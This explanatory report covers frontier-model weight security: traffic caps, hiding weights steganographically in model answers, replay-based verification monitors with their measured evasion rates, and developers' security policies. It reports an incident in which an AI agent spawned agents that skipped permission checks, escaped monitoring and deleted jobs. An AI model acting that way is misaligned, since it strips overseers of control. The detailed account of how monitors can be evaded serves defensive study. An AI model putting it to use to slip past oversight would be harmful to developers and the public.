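Research traffic is less predictable than customer traffic. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave the example of an employee who runs a large automated test and downloads all the results, or copies server logs for analysis. Greenblatt proposes putting researchers' computers in a neighbouring data centre with its own limit, so that most of the data never has to leave the site. This works only if researchers can do nearly all their analysis there.

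A cap does little to protect small secrets. The 2026 forum post considers a team that runs a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task. The team sends out about 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could send out a 10-megabyte adapter in about 20 minutes and a 200-megabyte one in about seven hours. Source code and research notes can be smaller still.

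A cap on network traffic also can't stop someone from walking out with a drive that holds the whole model. Greenblatt suggests a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. Even if the weights never leave, an intruder may be able to run the model secretly on the developer's machines. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than theft, because the developer may eventually notice and stop it.

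None of this evidence comes from testing a cap against a realistic theft attempt. Brown, Rivera and colleagues compressed real models but calculated theft times from assumptions. The paper on compressing answers measured the size of text, without an attacker. Anthropic's announcement includes no test results, and the SL5 document is a draft specification. A developer could run such a test safely by replacing the weights with a dummy file of the same size and asking a skilled team to try to smuggle it out. The SL5 draft builds on US government security controls that already call for exfiltration tests but let each organisation decide how often to run them.

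## How can weights hidden in ordinary answers be detected?

Any cap on outbound traffic has to let customers' answers through. A thief who controls an inference server could therefore encode pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers, while an accomplice with an ordinary account collects them. Hiding data in something that looks innocent is called steganography.

Reading the answers may not expose the thief. A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, so an answer can carry hidden data and still read well. A filter for strange wording would catch only a thief whose answers turned into gibberish. In their 2025 paper on inference servers, Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof that, if basic cryptography works, a thief can hide data so well that a given fast test flags the answers hardly more often than it flags ordinary text.

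The developer has more information than such a test uses. It has the model, the prompt and the random numbers that the server was supposed to use, so it can work out almost exactly which words an uncompromised server would have sent. Inference verification means regenerating a sample of answers on a trusted machine and checking for differences from what the server sent.

### How a random seed fixes the words

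A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token at random. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", the probabilities are 60% for "mat", 30% for "sofa" and 10% for "roof". The software can lay these out on a line from 0 to 1, so that "mat" covers 0 to 0.6, "sofa" 0.6 to 0.9 and "roof" 0.9 to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose range contains that number. For example, a draw of 0.72 gives "sofa".

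A fixed formula generates the sequence of random-looking draws from a starting number, the seed. If the developer records the seed, it can reproduce the 0.72 later. "Sofa" is then the only correct word, even though a customer would have found "mat" just as natural.

Many inference systems use a different procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, which gives the same probabilities. The software adds a random amount to each token's score and chooses the token *i* with the largest total,

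ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ is the random amount and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The seed determines every *g*ᵢ, so it again fixes the choice.

### Why an honest re-run still differs a little

A re-run does not always give the same tokens, so a single difference does not prove that something is wrong. The tokens can differ because computers round their numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

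The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server processes together. Processing requests together, called batching, is the most common source of such noise, according to Rinberg and colleagues. Mixture-of-experts models have another source because they send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. The choice of expert can also depend on which other requests are in the batch.

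Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a model's output varies by sending the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points the answers reached, every run that reached that point produced the same next token. About 5% of points had two different next tokens, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines under controlled load, 99.8% of points had only one next token.

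Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when they checked answers using the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates.

These differences mostly occur when the draw falls close to the boundary between two words. In the cat example, rounding might move the boundary between "mat" and "sofa" from 0.600 to 0.601. That changes the word only if the draw falls between the two numbers, and 0.72 is far from both. If the server sent "mat" on a draw of 0.72, rounding would be a very poor explanation.

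### Replaying a sample of answers

The system that Rinberg and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the customers records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and re-runs them with trusted copies of the model and code.
3. The security team investigates if the differences are larger than a set threshold.

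The verification server reads the recorded answer and works out, at each position, which token should have come next given the recorded text so far. If it wrote a fresh answer instead, one early rounding difference could make that answer diverge from the recorded one, and most of the later tokens would then fail to match. Reading also lets the server check all positions at once, so it typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as it would when writing.

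If a thief hides weights in many answers, even a small random sample is likely to include one of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. A thief could use fewer answers, but a model's weights are too large to fit into very few. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits, so 1 TB of weights takes at least 470 billion tokens. A service that sends out 1,000 GB of text a day sends about 250 billion tokens, at four bytes each. To finish within a year, the thief would have to use at least 0.5% of the service's tokens, even at 17 bits per token, which would produce gibberish. If answers are similar in length, a random sample of about 900 would then have a 99% chance of including at least one of the thief's.

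### How likely was this token?

Having an altered answer in the sample helps only if the verification server can tell it from an honest one. Rinberg and colleagues base their test on the fixed-seed sampling likelihood (FSSL). For a token *t* and a seed σ,

FSSL(*t* | σ) = the probability that an honest run with seed σ chooses *t*.

The remaining uncertainty comes from rounding and similar noise, because the seed has fixed the random draw. The rule flags a token *t* if FSSL(*t* | σ) < τ. The developer chooses the threshold τ by testing how many tokens it flags in traffic known to be harmless.

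Measuring this probability directly would take many re-runs, so the verification server estimates it from one by assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose that noise moves the draw in the cat example by about 0.001 either way (one standard deviation). If the draw is 0.72, "mat" is 120 standard deviations away and its likelihood is practically zero. If the draw is 0.6005, "sofa" has a likelihood of about 69% and "mat" about 31%, so either word would pass.

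Rinberg and colleagues also use the model's ranking of the tokens before any randomness is applied. A token that falls below the threshold counts as "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, for example in the first eight, and as "dangerous" if it ranks lower. This limits how much data a thief can hide in each kind of token. A choice among eight tokens carries at most 3 bits, while a free choice from the whole vocabulary carries about 17.

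### A limit that holds for any thief

A test against one hiding method says little about the next, so Rinberg and colleagues looked for a limit that applies to all of them. They describe theft as a game between a thief and a warden, who decides which answers may pass:

1. A random secret *X* of *n* bits stands in for the weights, and the game also draws a random seed σ.
2. The thief, who controls the server and knows both, writes an answer of up to ℓ tokens.
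3. The warden knows the seed but not the secret. If the warden flags the answer, the thief loses.
4. Otherwise, an accomplice outside reads the answer and tries to reconstruct the secret. In the main version of the game, the accomplice also knows the seed. The thief wins if the reconstruction is exactly right.

Rinberg and colleagues call a warden's rule (α, ε)-exfiltration secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no thief's probability of winning exceeds that of a blind guess, 2⁻ⁿ, by more than ε.

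Now suppose the warden passes an answer of ℓ tokens only if its likelihood under honest operation is at least 2^(−*r*ℓ), which amounts to an allowance of *r* bits per token. Then

Pr[thief wins] − 2⁻ⁿ ≤ (2^(*r*ℓ) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

The likelihoods of all possible answers add up to 1, so at most 2^(*r*ℓ) answers can each have a likelihood of 2^(−*r*ℓ) or more. The thief can safely send only those answers, and choosing among them conveys at most *r*ℓ bits. At 0.05 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry at most 25 bits.

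The theorem is much less useful for limiting false alarms. Its upper bound on the false-alarm rate α is *V*^ℓ × 2^(−*r*ℓ), where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless *r* is above about 17 bits per token. At that setting, the warden would let the thief use the whole channel. Developers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate.

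The limit on how much the thief can send is lower if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the server has restricted access to its random numbers. It is then slightly more than *p* × log₂ *q* bits per token, where *p* is the share of positions at which the warden would accept more than one token and *q* is the number of tokens it would accept there. If 2% of positions allow two tokens, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token.

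### What the developer has to trust

The limit covers only the words of the answers, and it depends on several parts of the system that the thief must not control.

| Assumption | Why the limit needs it |
|---|---|
| No side channels | A thief could otherwise send data through the timing of replies, for example, and leave the words unchanged |
| An honest verification server | A compromised one could approve everything |
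| Tamper-evident logs of every answer | A thief could otherwise log a correct answer and send a different one |
| Secret random sampling | A thief who knew which answers the server would check could use the others |
| Trustworthy seeds | A thief who could choose the seed could influence the words without causing any mismatch |

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about the last assumption. In their main threat model, outside attackers can control the seeds, but in an appendix they write that attackers must not be able to influence them. The appendix seems right, because a replay can't flag an answer that correctly follows a seed the attacker chose. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that developers stop users from setting seeds.

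The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. The server is easier to protect than an inference server because it can run slowly, use simpler code and send out little more than its verdicts. Rinberg and colleagues suggest air-gapping it almost completely, or using several servers run by independent teams. If an intruder has already changed the inference software, the developer can check against a version saved before the break-in.

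### Results on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (weights). They took 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens each. At each position, they counted the tokens that the check would have accepted and calculated how much data a choice among them could carry. This gives an upper limit on the data any hiding method could carry. They didn't simulate a real thief, who would probably achieve less.

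On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, less than 0.5% of the channel remained usable. In the earlier example of a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of daily traffic, that leaves under 5 GB a day for stolen data, so the theft would take over 200 days instead of one. The check was slightly less effective with long prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, and the introduction gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The results section shows the rate only in graphs, which plot it in per cent, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure. The rate applies to each token, so the difference is large for whole answers. About 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a wrongly flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, compared with over 99% at a rate of 1%.

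The prompts came from ordinary conversations, but an accomplice could choose prompts that produce many close calls, giving the thief more room to hide weights. Rinberg and colleagues say it is an open question how much more a motivated thief could send this way.

### Finding faulty servers with the same method

Servers can also send wrong tokens by accident. For several weeks in 2025, a bug stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts produced Thai or Chinese characters. DiFR uses replay to detect such faults and to check whether a company that runs a model for others has secretly switched to a cheaper version. Developers would therefore have a reason to run the check even if they thought weight theft unlikely.

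DiFR scores each token by how far it fell short of the one the verifier would have chosen:

gap = (ℓᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (ℓₛ + *T* × *g*ₛ),

where *v* is the verifier's token and *s* is the token the server sent. The gap is zero if they agree. One score is weak evidence, so DiFR averages many.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each set-up. DiFR needed 300 tokens to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). They compared it with a simpler test that measures how likely the tokens are without using the seed. Adjusting the altered model's temperature reduced the simpler test's performance almost to chance, but DiFR still worked.

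Another test of DiFR is closer to weight theft. It used a bug that, at 1% of positions, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from its top two tokens. A slow leak could look much the same. DiFR detected the bug on Llama 3.1 8B without needing many tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed when the honest comparison data came from two kinds of chip, because the normal differences between the chips hid the bug. It worked when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, or when the score gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

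Matching the verifier's hardware and software to the server's makes the check more sensitive, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the server's software may then be able to use it against the verifier too.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that compares the model's internal activations instead of its tokens. It can recognise 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it can't detect hidden data on its own, because a server could send any text with the correct activations for that text and still pass the check.

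### Could developers avoid the noise altogether?

On fixed hardware, special software can make every run identical. The verifier could then require an exact match, so the thief could not hide weights in the choice of words. But Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because real services use several kinds of chip and their own customised software.

Another option is cryptographic proofs, which let a checker confirm that a server did a calculation correctly without repeating it, but they are extremely slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 800 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

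*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only parts of the calculation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the method divides the calculation into 163 chunks, always checks two of them, and picks three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 chunks is false, the chance of picking it is about 1.9%. If 80 are false, the chance of picking at least one is about 87%. A thief who hides data in the answers needs to interfere only with the final choice of each token, so this kind of sampling would be a poor defence unless it always checked that choice.

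### Adding up evidence across answers

A developer that replays answers still has to decide how many odd tokens justify an alarm. A patient thief can keep each answer within normal variation. If each check has even a small chance of a false alarm, repeated checks will eventually produce one.

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine evidence from different answers. A thief might send all the weights to one user, spread them over many users, or use all the output of one chip, and no single way of grouping the answers suits every case.

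*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a method for one continuous stream of answers. It uses an e-process, a running score of the evidence that something is wrong. The developer can check the score after every answer without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

The method sets seven levels of margin, meaning how far the correct token was ahead of its nearest rival, and records for each level whether an answer contains a mismatch at that margin or wider. Recording only whether an answer contains a mismatch would be nearly useless, because 41% to 87% of harmless answers contained one in tests, depending on the model. On harmless traffic, tokens mismatched roughly 10–40% of the time at the narrowest margins but less than 0.1% of the time at the widest.

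Before monitoring starts, the developer measures how often this happens in trusted, harmless answers. It rounds the result up to allow for chance, which gives a rate *q* for each level. Each level then starts with a score of 1. After every answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The number λ determines how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor may set it only from earlier answers.

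Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 2. A mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On harmless traffic, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a thief causes mismatches in half of all answers, the score typically grows by about 50% per answer and passes 200 after about 14 answers.

The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1-in-200 (0.5%) chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the chance that the developer has set one of the rates too low. The probability of any false alarm is therefore at most 1%, as long as harmless traffic still resembles the traffic used to set the rates.

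### Thieves with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two kinds of thief. A seed-blind thief can't work out the verifier's expected token, so the mismatches it causes often fall where the correct choice was clear. A seed-aware thief can, and confines its changes to close calls, where honest mismatches also occur. In the table, each percentage is the share of 1,000 test streams that set off the alarm within 250 answers. The number in brackets is how many hidden bits the thief sent per token.

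| Model | Harmless tokens that mismatch | Seed-blind: median answers before alarm | Seed-aware: streams caught at three rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% (0.007), 46% (0.018), 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6% (0.010), 100% (0.026), 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 1.75% | 10 | 0% (0.010), 0% (0.024), 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.65% | 14 | 0% (0.007), 0% (0.017), 0% (0.030) |

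The monitor caught the seed-blind thief in every stream on every model. It did well against the seed-aware thief on the first two models at higher rates, but almost completely failed on the two mixture-of-experts models. Those two had three to four times as many harmless mismatches, including more at wide margins, which made the thief's mismatches harder to distinguish. The routing of tokens to experts is a plausible cause, but the four models differ in too many other ways to establish this.

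No harmless stream set off the alarm. This is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent successes would be, because each model's harmless streams were all drawn at random from the same 250 answers.

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 token classification, raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This rule never caught the seed-blind thief, whose tokens ranked near the top of the model's list and so counted only as "suspicious". But it raised false alarms on 98–100% of harmless streams, because honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token and rounding sometimes causes a mismatch at that token.

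That result mostly reflects the rule of flagging a stream at its first dangerous token, which Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed. Even a very low error rate per token can make a false alarm likely in a long stream. On Llama-3.2-3B, the rule flagged 98.4% of harmless streams, as expected if about four of the 250 answers contained a wrongly flagged token. Four errors in some 52,000 tokens is a rate of about 0.008%, close to the 0.01% in the 2025 paper's introduction. A rule that counted suspicious tokens over time might have done much better.

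Whether the thief knows the seed therefore matters a great deal. A developer could keep the seed from the inference server by choosing the tokens on a separate, isolated machine. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that a thief who fully controls the server can find the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume this in their harder test.

Developers can also make the accomplice's job harder by withholding the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which the tested decoder needs as well as the text. Anthropic's main API has no field for those probabilities, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. A thief could still switch to a slower method that needs only the text.

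### What could still get out

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the seed-aware thief sent 0.0304 bits per token without setting off an alarm. At 250 billion tokens a day, that is about 0.95 GB a day, so sending 1 TB would take roughly 1,050 days, or about 105 days if the thief could compress the weights tenfold. Both estimates assume that the thief controls every answer the service sends and that the monitor would keep missing the theft far beyond the 250 answers in the test.

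Small secrets are much harder to protect than the weights themselves. A 256-bit encryption key could be hidden in under 9,000 tokens at the same rate, or about 30 answers of the length in the test. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights only needs to smuggle out the key. Developers should therefore keep the keys for stored copies off the inference servers.

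An alarm may also come too late to protect a key. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every stream at 0.026 bits per token, but the median alarm came after 85 answers. By then, the thief had sent nearly 1,000 bits.

These delays include only the answers that the developer checks. If it replays one answer in 1,000, a median delay of 14 checked answers means about 14,000 answers sent. In that many answers, the seed-blind thief on Qwen3-30B-A3B would steal less than 60 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the weights but enough to hold thousands of passwords.

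After an alarm, the developer can isolate the server, slow the accounts that received the odd answers, and investigate who owns them. Account records are useful because the accomplice has to receive the data somehow. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest holding answers until they pass the check and regenerating those that fail. This could stop the data before it leaves, but doing it for every answer would mean checking them all and making customers wait.

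### Frontier models, live traffic and thieves who adapt

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and no published test covers a frontier model. Size alone may not be the main difficulty, since OLMoE had more harmless mismatches than the much larger Qwen3-32B. A developer would have to measure the noise of its own model on its own servers to know which results in the table apply.

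Live traffic is likely to be noisier than the traffic in the e-process tests, which handled one request at a time and so largely excluded the effects of batching. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. None of the three replay papers tested this. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could give a thief more room to hide weights. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme in "real-world settings", so it has apparently been tried in practice, but they report no results.

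A large service would also have many streams to monitor. If the developer monitored each of 10,000 servers separately with an alarm threshold of 200, the guarantee would allow up to about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 0.5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 2 million. Because the evidence multiplies with each answer, a steady leak would take only about 2.7 times as many answers to reach the higher threshold as to reach 200.

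Changes in normal traffic are harder to deal with. The 1% guarantee holds only if the mix of prompts, the model, the hardware and the software are the same as during the initial measurement. A popular new use of the service or a software update could change these conditions, and the developer would have to measure again. It would also have to be sure that nobody was already using the server to steal weights during that measurement, because the theft would be counted as normal traffic.

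The thieves in the tests didn't adapt their methods to the monitor. A thief who learned the normal rate of mismatches at each margin could try to stay below all seven rates, and the e-process would then have no evidence to add up. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues plan to use the full likelihood score of each token, which should provide more information than a yes or no at each of the seven margins. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of all three papers on replay, so a test by an independent team, free to adapt its attack to the monitor, would be especially informative.

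## How well are frontier developers' weights protected today?

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. A company at that level can probably keep out organised criminals, but not skilled hackers working for a government. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter for the ratings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently confirm the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

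Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If so, the ratings are informed estimates from outside. The true security level could be higher or lower, because reviewers without access can't see a company's secret controls or weaknesses such as a forgotten copy of the weights or a misconfigured network.

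At least one outside expert is more pessimistic than the headline rating. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". A company that falls short of SL3 may have gaps in its defenses even against crime syndicates and insiders. It is hard to tell from a single rating how serious the gaps are, because a company "just below" SL3 could have many small gaps or one large one.

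### Anthropic's own assessment

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are aimed at cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of unknown software flaws are out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop them. Its admission about its own security is good evidence because it has little to gain from looking weak, but its claim about competitors is less reliable because it can't inspect their systems.

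ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, lists ten controls on the weights. Most are the barriers and limits described earlier. The others include making staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, and rejecting sensitive commands from unapproved network locations. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. This is a reasonable way to avoid helping thieves, but it means readers don't know which controls have exceptions.

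Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also has gaps. In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and automated monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Quietly copying a file would not have caused such noticeable damage.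 Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters.

Where monitoring exists, it may read only a small sample of traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the year's cybersecurity incidents all occurred in a type of internal traffic, and Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2% of that type. If someone's misconduct involved 100 separate exchanges, a random 0.2% sample would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). This monitor is meant to detect misbehaving models, however, and network alarms might still catch a theft of weights.

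### What the developers promise

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a certain way. Anthropic has since narrowed those commitments twice.

Anthropic made the first change in May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

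The second and larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some measures Anthropic now only recommends were previously commitments. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out both lists.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
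|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research, plus central records of all critical development work, analysed by AI | Security roughly at SL4, and protection even against insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive |

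Anthropic says it made the change because one company can't make the world safe alone. It argues that if it stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It does promise that if it has a model in the last category and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

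Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that models might automate AI research as soon as early 2027. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of general security improvements by 1 July 2027. If both dates are right, a model in the third row could exist for months before the improvements meant to protect it are finished. Anthropic also says that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

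The policy also sets no threshold for hacking, a capability that states would want, so a big improvement in a model's hacking skills doesn't by itself raise the security target. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, but that decision limited who could use the model and didn't make its weights harder to steal.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale for its security recommendations. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Its SL2 recommendation for models with dangerous hacking skills is below the level where the reviews roughly placed OpenAI and Anthropic.

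The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes types of control, such as access management and regular outside audits, but does not specify what class of attacker they should stop. It says that OpenAI will halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI later paused some work on Astra and tightened its isolation before releasing it, as described earlier. The release implies that OpenAI considered the controls sufficient, but outsiders have little to test that judgement against because the framework names no class of attacker.

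### Did Anthropic keep its promise on corporate spies?

The most detailed public argument about whether a developer complies with its own policy concerns the companies that host Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer Claude from its data centres, as Amazon and Google already did. A critic then argued that Anthropic was breaking its policy.

The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the cloud companies that run machines holding Claude's weights. The critic argued that, with a senior executive's approval, a team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to such a machine, alter the access logs, and read the weights from memory while the model was running. Anthropic had published a paper on protecting models against such attacks, but the critic pointed out that most of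 the paper's measures weren't yet standard in data centres.

The dispute was partly about who counts as an insider. The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who could access systems that process the weights. If "insider" includes the staff of partner companies, the policy would exclude anyone at a cloud company who can get to the servers. The critic thought this reading unnatural because the policy referred to "internal employees".

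An Anthropic employee first replied that the scenario was out of scope, and later explained that they had understood the exclusion to cover people authorised to access the weights. On that reading, partner staff who can reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights are in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but added that this wasn't their decision and that they didn't know all the details. A senior member of Anthropic's security team said that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment.

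People disagree about whether physical access is enough to steal the weights. A defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. NCC Group's review is good evidence that Nitro would stop a lone technician, but weaker evidence that it would stop a team whose employer controls the building, the hardware and the logs.

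The critic considered an attempt unlikely, with perhaps a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think it worth the risk within a year, because the legal and commercial consequences of getting caught would be enormous. The critic's main complaint was that Anthropic had promised more in writing than it could deliver. An Anthropic employee said that these staff were in scope, and the remaining disagreement is about facts that outsiders can't check, so the alleged breach is neither proved nor refuted. The allegation is still relevant because Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers.

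### What outsiders have tested

Outsiders have broken into frontier developers' systems, though not necessarily near the weights. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got into OpenAI's systems with help from Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. The success of such a small team is worrying, since RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand ten experienced professionals working for months. But RAND's levels concern the weights, which should sit behind further barriers, so the break-in doesn't show which level OpenAI meets.

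A member of the research organisation METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The tester had inside access, but the exercise did not test the barriers around the weights.

Reviews of written reports are also limited in scope. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, but not the security appendix. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Otherwise, Anthropic doesn't necessarily have to show anyone outside the company the redacted caveats on its security controls. The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed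 its procedures, but not whether they worked.

A full review would be more useful for assessing weight security than an ordinary audit, because the reviewers would see a nearly unredacted report and publish their opinion of its reasoning and redactions. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. It could ask one to test the security of its weights and let that evaluator publish a rating but not the details of any weakness.

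### Why a lack of known thefts would prove little

The leaks RAND counted, of models from Meta and Mistral, became known because copies appeared online. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer would still have its own copy, and the government could run the stolen one on private machines without sending anything back to the developer.

The absence of a public report may be only weak evidence that a model's weights have not been stolen. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If no report has appeared, the chance of a theft falls only to about 15% (0.14 / 0.94). If 90% of thefts became public, it would fall to about 2%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how good developers are at detecting theft and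 how willing they are to report it.

Recent experience gives reason to doubt frontier developers' ability to detect incidents. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of those it disclosed in July. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

In another case, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. This is apparently the contractor incident that Bloomberg reported while Anthropic was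 still investigating.

The same article's title refers to a different failure, in which Anthropic ran traffic from about 50,000 contractors for 11 months without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The failure did not involve weights, but a similar error in an exfiltration alarm would be much harder to remedy, because the company might have no stored conversations to search.

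### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't require a particular RAND security level. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is consistent with RAND's view that there is little point in guarding what is already public.

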